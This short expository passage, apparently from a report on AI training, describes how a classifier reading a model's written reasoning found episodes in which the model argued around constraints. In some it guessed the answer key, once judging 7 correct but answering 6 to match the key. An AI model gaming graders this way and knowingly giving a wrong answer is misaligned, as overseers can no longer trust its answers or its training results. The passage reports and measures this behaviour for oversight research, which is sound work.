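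Written reasoning can also reveal an exploit that the final answer hides. In separate work on the training of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used a classifier to find episodes in which the model recognized a constraint and argued its way around it. In about 15% of those, the model guessed what the answer key contained. In one example, it settles on 7 as the correct answer, then gives 6 because the key probably has 6. The published rates imply that such guesses made up roughly 0.3% to 0.5% of training episodes, so a person reading 299 random episodes would expect to find about one. The classifier can find many more, but only where the model wrote the guess down.
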